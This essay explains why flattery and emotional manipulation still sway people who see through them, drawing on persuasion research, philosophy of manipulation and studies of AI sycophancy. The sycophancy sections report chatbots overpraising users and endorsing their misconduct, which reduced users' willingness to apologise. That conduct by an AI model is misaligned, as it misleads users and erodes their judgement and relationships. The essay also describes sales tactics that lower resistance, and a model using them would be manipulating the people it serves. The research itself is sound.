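# Why flattery and emotional manipulation can work on people who recognise them

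## What flattery, resistance and recognised manipulation mean

Flattery and emotional manipulation are forms of social influence that work through a person's feelings about themselves, about whoever is addressing them, or about refusing. Psychologists and consumer researchers have studied them mostly between people and in advertising, philosophers have argued over what makes them wrong, and researchers now also study them in chatbots. Many people suppose that such influence works only while it goes unnoticed. Testing this requires defining both "noticing" and "manipulation".

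In an invented case, Denise pastes a short story into a writing app. The app displays "Stunning opening. You have a rare ear for dialogue," above an offer of a $12-a-month premium plan for writers who take their work seriously. Denise has used enough apps to recognise the sales tactic. She rolls her eyes but still feels rather pleased, and she subscribes. Three months later, when she tries to cancel, the app displays "Your story is still waiting for its ending. Are you sure you want to give up on it?" She finds this ridiculous but keeps the plan for another month.

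The compliment is flattery, which is praise given to gain something from the person praised, whether or not the praise is true. The cancellation screen uses emotional framing, because its wording persuades through guilt when its content is only a yes-or-no question about billing. If the cancel button is also small, grey and three menus deep, the whole arrangement is a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards choices that serve the provider and that they would not otherwise make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) includes a related term, "sludge", Cass Sunstein's word for deliberate efforts to make an action harder so that fewer people take it. A dark pattern can use this kind of friction, emotion or both.

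Resistance is what Denise does to avoid being persuaded. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish wanting to resist from simply not being persuaded. A person can ignore a dull offer without defending against anything, and can also resist hard and still pay. They group the ways of resisting into four clusters. Denise could avoid the message by closing the panel unread. She could contest its content (the opening is ordinary), its source (a software company is no judge of fiction) or its tactic (this is sales patter). She could process it with a bias, giving little weight to whatever does not suit her. Or she could reassure herself by recalling that she has written happily for years without a paid plan.

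### From noticing to acting

Successfully defending against a manipulative message takes four steps, each of which can happen without the next: noticing the tactic, attributing a motive to the sender, correcting one's judgement, and acting on the correction.

Denise notices the tactic when she recognises the compliment as the kind of gushing remark that apps produce, even if she has no idea why it is there. She attributes a motive when she concludes that the company put it there to sell the plan. Many people who notice the gushing never draw that conclusion, because they put it down to house style or a clumsy program. Inferring a motive takes some effort. According to the textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that it depends on how readily the thought of a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the person has to spare. Temperament also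 matters. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people mainly concerned with avoiding losses with people mainly concerned with making gains. The two groups judged brands alike when the manipulative intent was glaring and when it was not salient at all, so the difference in vigilance showed only in between, where most everyday flattery falls.

Correcting one's judgement means removing the message's influence on it. People usually do this by discounting, which means lowering their judgement of a message or its source after seeing an ulterior motive. This is difficult for Denise because she has several judgements to correct: how good her story is, how far to trust the company, and whether the plan is worth twelve dollars. She also has to guess how much the compliment affected each one. Even if she discounts the words completely, her mood may stay slightly better, and experiments on discounted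 flattery examine that possibility.

The last step is to act. At the cancellation screen, Denise recognises the guilt trip, knows why the company uses it, and has decided that the plan is not worth the money, but she still does not press the button.

Recognition is only seeing that a message is an attempt to influence. A survey that asks people whether a message felt manipulative will show that they noticed the tactic, and perhaps that they guessed the motive, but not whether they corrected for it or did anything differently. The four steps are a way of sorting evidence, and people need not go through them in order. Fransen and colleagues cite research in which people used their knowledge of persuasion automatically, without being aware of it.

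### Why recognition ought to raise resistance

Two well-established theories give reasons to expect that people who recognise a tactic will resist it better. One theory comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. They called this persuasion knowledge. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as literacy in common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. It therefore helps people notice a tactic and gives them a motive to resist it.

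In the model, a tactic's meaning changes when a person detects it. Before, "a rare ear for dialogue" was information about Denise's writing. Now it is information about how the company sells subscriptions, which gives her no reason to think better of her story. This change of meaning may lead her to resist, but it need not. Friestad and Wright wrote about coping, and they had in mind consumers who use a sales pitch to refine their opinion of the product and the seller. Someone can cope with a pitch by recognising it, forming a view of the company and buying anyway. So the model does not predict that people who recognise a tactic will refuse, although it is often read that way.

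On the whole, research suggests that recognising persuasion helps people resist it. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies), reports that in most of them persuasion knowledge increased coping responses and made people judge marketers' actions less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. Labels that disclose paid content have a similar effect. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers and found that disclosure increased recognition and resistance and made attitudes towards the brand less favourable.

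The other, older theory is Jack Brehm's. He proposed in 1966 that people who feel pushed acquire an urge to reassert their freedom, which he called reactance. In his theory, a person believes they are free to do something, something threatens that freedom, the threat produces reactance, and reactance drives the person to restore the freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires* counts attempted persuasion itself as one of these threats, because it is a form of social pressure. Fransen and colleagues add that people often take a persuasive attempt as a threat even when it agrees with their beliefs or serves their interests, and that it can cause a boomerang effect, in which they do more of what the message discouraged. Later researchers describe reactance as a mixture of anger and counterarguing. Some people are more prone to it than others, and psychologists measure this with questionnaire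 items such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me".

Together, the theories seem to support the prediction that flattery and manipulation work less well on people who recognise them. A compliment loses its meaning when people see the motive behind it, and people resist when they notice they are being pushed. Warning people that a persuasive message is coming relies on the same logic.

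This prediction has two weaknesses, though. First, reactance requires a felt threat to freedom, and a compliment does not feel like one. *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* draws on research in which pressuring messages tended to produce opposition, and argues that validating ones may persuade more. (The "recognition" in its title means feeling recognised, not spotting a tactic.) By that reasoning, Denise should bristle at the cancellation screen but hardly at all at the praise. Second, the prediction assumes that people who notice a tactic will correct for it before they act.

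### Must manipulation be hidden?

Some philosophers would say that Denise was never manipulated, since she saw what was going on. The best-known defence of this view, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Covert means that the targets are unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it if they tried. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which openly removes options. People who are manipulated find out afterwards, if ever, and feel tricked.

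Susser and colleagues address the objection that people guilt and tempt one another openly. They reply that in most such cases someone tried to hide the influence and failed. Once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account along with everything else when they decide. On this view, a guilt trip that the target sees through is a failed attempt at manipulation.

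The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection more weight. Its opening list of everyday tactics includes charming someone into wanting to please you, making them feel guilty, and nagging them endlessly, and most of these are hard to miss while they are happening. Some philosophers respond that only the intention behind the influence must be hidden, so the target can know you are working on them but not what you are really after. This version also fails, because a teenager who nags for a new phone has no secret aim.

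Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes a case, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He conceals nothing, yet she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another case, Zaire works in online marketing and is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Zaire is fictional, so her case is not evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that there is no contradiction in someone understanding exactly how they are being influenced and being moved anyway.

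Besides intuitions about cases, Klenk's argument rests on the consequences of requiring manipulation to be hidden. Under that requirement, whether a salesman manipulated a customer depends on whether the customer happened to notice, when it should depend on what the salesman did. Worse, targets who could have seen through the manipulation seem at fault for missing it. Policy then shifts towards educating the public, which is usually easier politically than restraining manipulators.

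Hiddenness distinguished manipulation from coercion, so an account that gives it up needs another criterion. Klenk proposes carelessness, meaning that manipulators choose a means of influence without caring whether it reveals to their targets any reasons to do what the manipulators want. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk renames this indifference, because "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators, and many manipulators plan with great care. The company behind Denise's app fits the description if it chose the cancellation screen because the screen keeps subscribers, and would have chosen it even if the screen gave her no reason to stay.

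The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025), which fits Denise at the cancellation screen even better. It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people into a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads them into akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Someone who has noticed the manipulation, understood it and corrected for it, but still fails to act, is showing akrasia. Shlomo Cohen, for one, has questioned whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

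Manipulation here means influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in how people judge or feel, whether or not it is hidden. Susser and colleagues define it similarly but require it to be covert. Their reply about open guilt trips depends on the empirical assumption that people can account for an influence they know about, so that noticing it leads them to correct for it. That may usually be true, but it is the point in doubt, so the definition should not assume it.

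The wider definition lets in some awkward cases. Dressing up for a job interview is an attempt at non-rational influence, but hardly anybody would call it manipulation. Cohen, who counts a great deal of harmless social smoothing as manipulation, concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Because the definition no longer requires secrecy, it depends on the word "exploiting", and reasonable people will disagree about whether some compliments qualify.

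### Flattery, praise, agreement and sycophancy

Sincere praise expresses an evaluation that the speaker holds, only to share it or to encourage. Flattery may use the same words but has a different aim, so a tailor who truly thinks the jacket suits you, and tells you so in order to sell it, is flattering you. Communication researchers usually define flattery as excessive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes it as overt, excessive and often strategic praise that plays to vanity to secure some benefit. The paper adds that flattery, unlike deception, need not contain a falsehood. Flattery can instead rely on partial truths and leave out faults.

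Agreement differs from praise because people agree with a claim but praise a person, an effort or a piece of work. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Praise* that a chatbot can disagree with users while praising them lavishly, or agree without praising them. Validating a feeling also differs from praise, since "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't evaluate anyone.

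Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts warrant. Unlike flattery, it is defined by excess rather than by aim, so identifying it requires a baseline. For agreement, the baseline is fairly easy to set. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a false claim even though it gives the right answer under a neutral prompt. Praise has no correct answer to compare against, so Vennemeyer and colleagues score the praise in a reply, *P*, and estimate the praise that the situation warrants, *W*. The warranted praise rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect of that user, so solving 5 + 5 warrants praise for a five-year-old but not for a mathematics professor. Excess praise is then max(0, *P* − *W*), which means that too little praise never counts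 as sycophancy.

By this measure, 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate depended heavily on the subject. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where nobody can look up whether the user did well. People also differ on what counts as excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies as excessive or not reached an agreement of 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

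Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy differently. They require a cue from the user (a belief, a preference or a view of themselves), a reply that shifts towards the cue, and a resulting loss of accuracy, scrutiny or proper correction. Warmth and empathy alone do not qualify, and neither does honest agreement. The two definitions can give different results for the compliment from Denise's app. If her opening was mediocre, the compliment is more than it deserved and is sycophantic by Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure. It is debatable whether it meets Li, Barry and colleagues' definition, because Denise only pasted in a story, which may not count as a cue. If the opening was excellent, the compliment is not sycophantic under either definition, but it is still flattery because the company put it above an offer.

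Du and colleagues stress that human sycophants pursue their own ends, while an AI system has no conscious goals and its excessive agreement emerges from training data and from objectives that favour agreement over accuracy. A chatbot can therefore overpraise without anyone having planned to profit from the praise, which makes the motive unusually hard to see. Vennemeyer and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that users generally do not perceive praise from AI as strategically motivated. A person who thinks a compliment is overdone but harmless has noticed the tactic but sees no motive behind it, and so has little reason to discount the praise.

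## How praise and friendly framing lower resistance

A compliment can lower Denise's guard before she wonders why the app displayed it. This is easier to explain if we treat her reluctance as something a persuader can work on directly. Knowles and Linn (2004) argue in *Resistance and Persuasion* that most research on influence has looked for ways to make a message stronger and paid little attention to what holds the listener back.

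### Adding attractions and removing reluctance

Knowles and Linn's model starts with a story by the psychologist Kurt Lewin. A child's toy has floated into the surf. She runs towards it but stops ten steps short, too frightened of the waves to go on and wanting the toy too much to leave. Someone who wants her to reach it can make the toy more attractive, which they call an Alpha strategy, or make the water less frightening, which they call an Omega strategy. Their example of an Omega strategy is the serpent in Genesis, which answered Eve's fear of death by telling her she would not die.

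In this model, a person acts when the forces drawing them towards something exceed the forces holding them back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Denise's wish for the premium plan is 5 and her reluctance is 7. The company can cut the price until her wish reaches 8, or it can lower her reluctance to 4. Either change would lead her to subscribe.

Flattery can both make an offer more attractive and weaken reluctance to accept it. Knowles and Linn say that the prospect of being liked adds to an offer's appeal, and a compliment holds out that prospect. They also list raising someone's self-esteem as a way to weaken reluctance. In a variant they take from the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, the praise itself makes it hard to disagree. For example, a car salesman tells a doubtful customer who drives for a living that he, of all people, knows what good brakes are worth. The customer can keep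 his standing as an expert only by agreeing. Denise's app does something similar when it places "a rare ear for dialogue" above a plan for writers who take their work seriously, because turning down the plan would then seem inconsistent with the praise.

A money-back guarantee also weakens reluctance, and Knowles and Linn credit Wal-Mart's guarantee with some of the company's growth. But a guarantee gives shoppers a good reason to worry less, because they can return a refrigerator that doesn't fit. A compliment doesn't change the deal, so if Denise worries less about the twelve dollars after reading it, she has no better reason to. Praise is therefore cheap for a seller to use and easy to misuse.

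### Why people believe praise of themselves

People generally like to think well of themselves, a desire psychologists call the self-enhancement motive, and they accept flattering evidence more readily than unflattering evidence. Cialdini and Goldstein's *Social Influence* lists three goals that make people open to influence: seeing the world accurately, having good relationships and keeping a favourable view of themselves. Praise from a friendly source serves the last two at once, so only the wish for accuracy gives people a reason to resist it.

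People tend to interpret flattery in ways that serve themselves, as the title of social psychologist Roos Vonk's 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, suggests. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* defines the term as anything people do to make others like them, including flattery, favours and smiling. Onlookers notice it quickly, especially when a subordinate flatters a boss, because the subordinate obviously depends on the boss. The boss is less suspicious. Vonk draws on Edward Jones, who wrote a seminal 1964 book on ingratiation, for the idea of an unspoken conspiracy between flatterer and target. The flatterer gains goodwill and the target feels admired, so neither has much reason to look closely. Often the flatterer doesn't notice the flattery either.

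Self-enhancement therefore mainly affects the motive people attribute to a flatterer. Denise can see that the compliment gushes, but she can think "they may have a point" without the discomfort of thinking "they tell everyone this." *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) gives a similar explanation of why bosses reward flatterers. Most people already see themselves fairly positively, so a compliment seems accurate to them and they have no reason to look for a hidden motive.

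Onlookers may react worse to flattery than its targets do partly because of envy, not only because they see it more clearly. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who watched someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. The onlookers' spontaneous reaction to the flatterer was negative because they compared themselves with the person being complimented, though on reflection they might think well of the flatterer.

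Across seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader grant a favour to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They reasoned that anyone who had seen through it would have refused. The researchers note that the leader may have recognised the flattery and granted the favour anyway.

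### When a secure person defends less

Praise can also lower resistance to unrelated messages. Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation is one possible explanation. People want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and they resist an argument against something they believe because it slightly threatens that view. If something else has just confirmed their worth, they can consider the argument more openly.

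In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele gave people with firm views on capital punishment a report that contradicted those views. Participants who had first affirmed an important personal value unrelated to the topic found the opposing evidence more convincing than the others did. Jacks and O'Brien, in a chapter of Knowles and Linn's book, report a similar effect using methods closer to flattery. People agreed more readily with an unrelated persuasive message after the researchers had praised them, reminded them of their best achievements or let them succeed at a task. Knowles and Linn suggest that people who feel capable see less need to be wary because they expect to cope with whatever goes wrong.

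In the capital punishment experiment, lower resistance helped participants give a fairer hearing to evidence they would otherwise have dismissed. The same openness could equally help a salesman persuade a customer.

Self-affirmation made people easier to persuade in one experiment but harder to flatter in another. In the second, which Medical Economics summarises, openly self-interested praise from a shop worked better on students who had just criticised themselves and less well on students who had just affirmed themselves. A possible explanation is that someone who already feels worthy has less need for a compliment and less to fear from an argument. If this conjecture is right, Denise is most susceptible to "a rare ear for dialogue" on the day a magazine rejects her story, and most open to a reasoned case for the plan on the day one accepts it.

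### Good mood, liking and debt

Praise is pleasant to hear, and people in a good mood examine arguments less closely. In *Mood and Persuasion* (1990), Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack put students into a happy or a sad mood and then gave them strong or weak arguments for a position they disliked. Sad students changed their minds only when the arguments were strong, while happy students changed theirs about equally for strong and weak arguments, unless the researchers told them to concentrate on the content.

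Distraction has a similar effect. In an experiment described by Knowles and Linn, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) asked people to keep track of flashing lights while they listened to a message about university tuition. The lights made a poor message more persuasive by interrupting listeners' objections, and a good message less persuasive by interrupting their approving thoughts. If a pleasant mood works the same way, praise helps the weakest offers most, and a seller with an excellent product would do better to keep the customer's attention on the product.

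According to Rogers and colleagues, people find it hard not to like someone who thinks highly of them, and they feel indebted, so they look for a way to return the compliment. Refusing a request then feels uncomfortable. The flatterer's gratitude for a yes is immediate and certain, while the consequences, such as what neighbours or colleagues will think or next month's bill, are vague and some way off.

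A sense of debt can influence people even when they don't like the person they feel indebted to. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, which Knowles and Linn cite, offering people a soft drink doubled sales of raffle tickets that cost two and a half times as much as the drink, even when the salesperson was rather unfriendly. A compliment creates both liking and a sense of debt, so their effects are hard to separate.

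Praise can please people even when they have some doubt about its sincerity. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, faces on a screen praised the participants, who rated some of the praise as more flattering than the rest. The more flattering praise still made them happier and made them like the face more than the control condition did, though sincere praise had a larger effect on both. Participants with a stronger desire for praise tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the sincere face and the flattering one (correlation −0.42).

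### How large the effects are

It is easy to overestimate the combined effect of these mechanisms because most of them are plausible. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the experimental and workplace research and found that ingratiation slightly improved ratings of a person's performance and improved liking for that person significantly more. The forum post *Political Skills which Increase Income* tabulates the effect sizes from the 69 studies. Flattery had the largest effect of the main tactics (*d* = 0.31), ahead of agreeing with the other person's opinions (0.23). Doing favours had an effect of only 0.05, which suggests that making people feel indebted does little to improve how they judge you, though it may still make them more likely to buy raffle tickets from you.

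A *d* of 0.31 is small to medium. If the scores follow a bell curve and you pick one person who received flattery and one who didn't, the flattered person will rate the flatterer higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Flattery had its widest lead when subordinates used it on superiors.

Gordon also found that the effect depended on who did the judging. Targets judged more generously than onlookers, which is consistent with Vonk's account. Similarly, in pooled studies of job interviews, candidates' efforts to make a good impression raised their ratings more when the interviewer did the rating than when an observer did.

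According to the forum post, flattery also works less well when people realise what the flatterer is doing, but they generally still appreciate it. That fits the idea that recognition weakens flattery without cancelling it. However, the average effect of ingratiation outside the laboratory was negative in Gordon's data. A reader of the post suggested that ingratiation fools strangers for an hour but annoys colleagues over the years. A reply drawing on Gordon's tables pointed out that the difference between laboratory and field results is no longer significant after allowing for how transparent the ingratiation was. So flattery between people who know each other may do worse mainly because it is easier to spot, and clumsy flattery can leave the flatterer worse off than saying nothing.

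### Friendly wording without praise

A message can be friendly without complimenting anyone. The most studied wording is the gain frame, which describes what people get by doing something ("if you floss, you'll keep your teeth"), while the loss frame describes what they lose by not doing it. O'Keefe and Jensen (2006) pooled 165 comparisons with about 50,000 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness, so for most purposes a positive frame alone adds very little persuasive power. Gain frames were more persuasive in encouraging people to prevent disease, and the researchers suggested that threatening messages may provoke reactance there.

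Telling people that they may refuse a request can make them more likely to agree to it. In a French study by Guéguen and Pascual (2000), a stranger asked passers-by for bus money. About one in ten gave some. When the stranger added that they were free to accept or refuse, nearly half did. Carpenter (2013) pooled 42 studies of this phrase and found that it raised compliance in most settings, though less when people did not have to act on the spot. The phrase removes the felt threat to freedom that produces reactance, and the person asking gives up nothing by saying it, since the passer-by was always free to refuse.

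Making a request smaller lowers resistance in a similar way. In a door-to-door collection for the American Cancer Society, described by Knowles and Linn, 29% of households gave when the collector simply asked for a contribution, and 50% gave when the collector added "Even a penny will help". The average gift hardly changed. Salespeople go further and present the whole encounter as something other than a sale. An insurance agent, for example, calls to review how well your savings are protected and never mentions selling you a policy. The agent then seems like a consultant, and people who are on guard against salespeople are not in the habit of being on guard against consultants.

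These techniques lead the listener to see the situation as a free choice, a trivial favour or a piece of advice. A gain frame, by contrast, only makes the message sound more cheerful, and the listener still clearly knows that someone is urging them to do something.

### Machines that praise and agree

In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass tested whether praise still works when it comes from a computer. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The people in the flattery group knew that the praise had no connection with how well they had done. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and rated the computer more highly than the people who got neutral feedback, and their answers resembled those of the group who took the praise to be sincere. The sample was small, but later studies had similar results.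 *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarises several, including one by Johnson, Gardner and colleagues in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from humans.

Those programs delivered stock phrases. A chatbot can respond to what a particular user has done, often by approving of it with little or no explicit praise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. They first measured how common it was in 11 models of the GPT-4o generation, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, using 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than human advisers did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved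 badly. The community had answered yes in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder quotes a case from the study in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

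Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then measured how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Each read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. They then wrote to the other person in the dispute and rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had set either to endorse or to challenge them. The endorsing model endorsed people about as often as commercial chatbots do. The researchers explain in their 2025 preprint that they steered people towards fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts, partly to spare them distress.

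Endorsement raised people's sense of being right by about 2 points (62%) in the first experiment with imagined disputes, 1.5 points (43%) in the second and 1 point (25%) in the live chats. It lowered their willingness to apologise or put things right by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In the messages people wrote, 75% of those who had read a challenging reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

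The changes of 10% and 25% in the live chats are modest, but striking for a single conversation about a quarrel the person had already lived through. The study had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore compare a model that endorses with one that disapproves, and they don't separate the effect of the flattery from that of the criticism.

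An adviser's approval is evidence that you did nothing wrong only if the adviser would have told you otherwise had you behaved badly. In the endorsing condition, the replies approved of participants regardless of how they had behaved. Participants may still have been sensible to give the approval some weight, since the adviser had heard their side. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so people who read them had less material with which to argue back, however carefully they thought.

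In one of two experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly, human-sounding endorsement increased people's sense of being right no more than a flat, machine-like one did. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it rated it lower in quality and trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Being told the source did not warn them about flattery, so the experiment did not test whether recognising flattery reduces its effect. It does show that people can trust an adviser less and still be influenced just as much.

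Participants generally did not seem to notice a bias, and often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the label, the more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more an endorsing reply raised their sense of being right and reduced their willingness to make amends.

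## Why discounted flattery still improves attitudes

Cheng and colleagues' chatbot experiments do not show what happens to people who notice the flattery. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), by the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, examines flattery so blatant that hardly anyone could miss it. It provides the most direct evidence that people can discount a compliment and still think better of whoever gave it.

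### The department store leaflet

Chan and Sengupta gave students a leaflet from a fictional department store that described the shop and complimented readers on their taste in clothes and eye for fashion. The shop could not have known how its readers dressed, and it obviously wanted to sell them something. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly classed the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive. They had therefore completed the first two of the four steps in a successful defence, noticing the tactic and attributing a motive to it.

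The researchers then asked participants to rate the leaflet and the store. Some had only five seconds for each question, and others could take as long as they wanted. Five seconds leaves little time for second thoughts, so Chan and Sengupta took the hurried answers as a measure of the quick attitude, the evaluation that comes to mind at once, and the unhurried ones as a measure of the considered attitude, formed after reflection. The hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably, according to a digest from the researchers' own university in Hong Kong, HKUST.

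HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes a study in which the researchers tested which attitude mattered later. They asked 55 students about the store, then asked them again three days later what they thought of it and whether they would shop there. The students' quick attitudes predicted how likely they said they were to buy from the store and join its club better than their considered attitudes did.

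In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose straight after reading, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. At first, discounting seems to have cancelled most of the compliment's advantage without turning people against the store.

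The 26-point gap is large but probably imprecise. If the coupon experiment was about as big as the study with 55 students, with 27 or 28 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 50 points. Flattery may also have made one leaflet easier to remember, and after three days people may prefer whichever shop they remember.

Chan and Sengupta also had some participants read that the store had a limited range of clothes and high prices. These participants' considered attitude towards the store worsened, but their quick attitude did not.

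Chan and Sengupta also ran the experiment in which self-affirmation weakened the effect of a shop's praise. Self-affirmation narrowed the gap between the two attitudes by lowering the quick one, not by making people better at discounting the praise. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* drew on the research to recommend that managers flatter even customers they hardly know.

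### A second judgement on top of the first

Chan and Sengupta explained their results with the theory of dual attitudes, which the psychologists Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler set out in 2000. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler argued that a new attitude may override an old one without replacing it, as most theories had assumed it did. The person then has two evaluations of the same thing, one quick and one considered. The quick one prevails unless the person has enough mental capacity to retrieve the considered one and it is strong enough to override the quick one. They added that earlier research may have exaggerated how easily people change their minds, because it had measured only considered attitudes.

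In the leaflet experiment, both evaluations form within about a minute. A reader feels pleased and warms to the store, then thinks "they say that to everyone" and judges it less favourably. On this theory, the second judgement forms alongside the first and does not change it.

Other psychologists accept that the first evaluation survives but doubt that people keep two separate attitudes. Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007), in *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, object to the common version of the theory, in which the two attitudes are stored in different memory systems, arise from different mental processes and govern different situations. In their model, a person has one set of associations and can tag any of them as true or false. A reader of the leaflet links the store with "good" and then tags that link "false, it was a sales pitch". The tag is attached to the evaluation and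 only indirectly to the store, so retrieving it takes an extra step and quick measures mostly don't detect it.

Petty and colleagues explain why mentally tagging a compliment as false is a weak defence. People treat an untagged evaluation as true until they have evidence against it, and negating one takes motivation and effort. It also matters when the negation comes. Someone who hears "John is not clean" can sometimes store the opposite, "John is messy". Someone who hears "John is clean" and later learns that this is false is less likely to do so, and keeps the link between John and cleanliness. Flattery usually follows the second pattern, because people hear the compliment before they suspect it.

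The same model covers unpleasant manipulation. Petty and colleagues imagine a smoker who sees a campaign full of photographs of blackened lungs and starts to feel uneasy whenever he opens a packet. When a friend points out that the campaign is manipulative, the smoker agrees, resents it and says he likes smoking as much as ever, but he still feels uneasy. Like the readers of the leaflet, he is affected by a tactic he has recognised and rejected.

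Tags can also fade. In the sleeper effect, people reject a strong message because it comes from a poor source, then move towards it over the following weeks. Petty and colleagues suggest that the evaluation remains while its link to the tag weakens. The students' suspicion of the store may have faded in the same way over three days. The model implies that discounting should last longer when people have thought hard about it or recalled it often, so a shopper who works out why the compliment is worthless should be less susceptible than one who simply dismisses it. It also implies that people whose quick and considered attitudes differ most at the start should change most afterwards, though nobody had tested this when the paper appeared.

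One of their experiments supports the idea that quick evaluations lag behind considered ones. Participants first learned to like or dislike a stranger through repeated pairings with pleasant or unpleasant things. They then found out whether the stranger shared their opinions. When this new information contradicted their first impression, their considered ratings followed it more closely than their quick reactions did.

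Another finding counts against the view that the two attitudes are independent. Briñol, Petty and Wheeler measured how far people's quick and considered evaluations of themselves differed. The more they differed, the more carefully people weighed the arguments in a message about eating vegetables, provided the message presented the subject as personally relevant. If the two evaluations did not interact, a mismatch between them should not matter. A mismatch may even help, because someone who both likes and distrusts a shop has a reason to read the small print.

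### Why people correct too little

The theories so far explain why the first evaluation survives, but not why the considered attitude, which people reach with time to think, might still be too favourable. People cannot correct a judgement exactly because they have no direct way to find out what it would have been without the compliment.

Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with Ms Green, a partner in a law firm who interviews a young African-American lawyer and finds him arrogant. She argues against hiring him, then wonders whether his race influenced her. She cannot tell by introspection, because she is aware of her impression but not of how it formed. Wilson and Brekke (1994) used the term "mental contamination" for unwanted judgements, feelings or behaviour caused by mental processes that people are unaware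 of or cannot control.

Wilson and Brekke's 1994 survey, which Bet On It's *Overcoming Bias* quotes, covers studies that warned people about an influence or drew attention to it. In some studies people removed its effect. In others they adjusted too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than usual. When they realise that something arbitrary put kindness in their minds, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

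Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model explains this variety. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) applies the model to persuasion. To correct for a bias, people must look for one, find a possible source, have some idea of the direction and size of its effect, and be willing and able to adjust their judgement. They correct for the bias they believe they have, which may be larger or smaller than the real one, or may not exist. Thinking harder about the subject does not help if they never suspect a bias.

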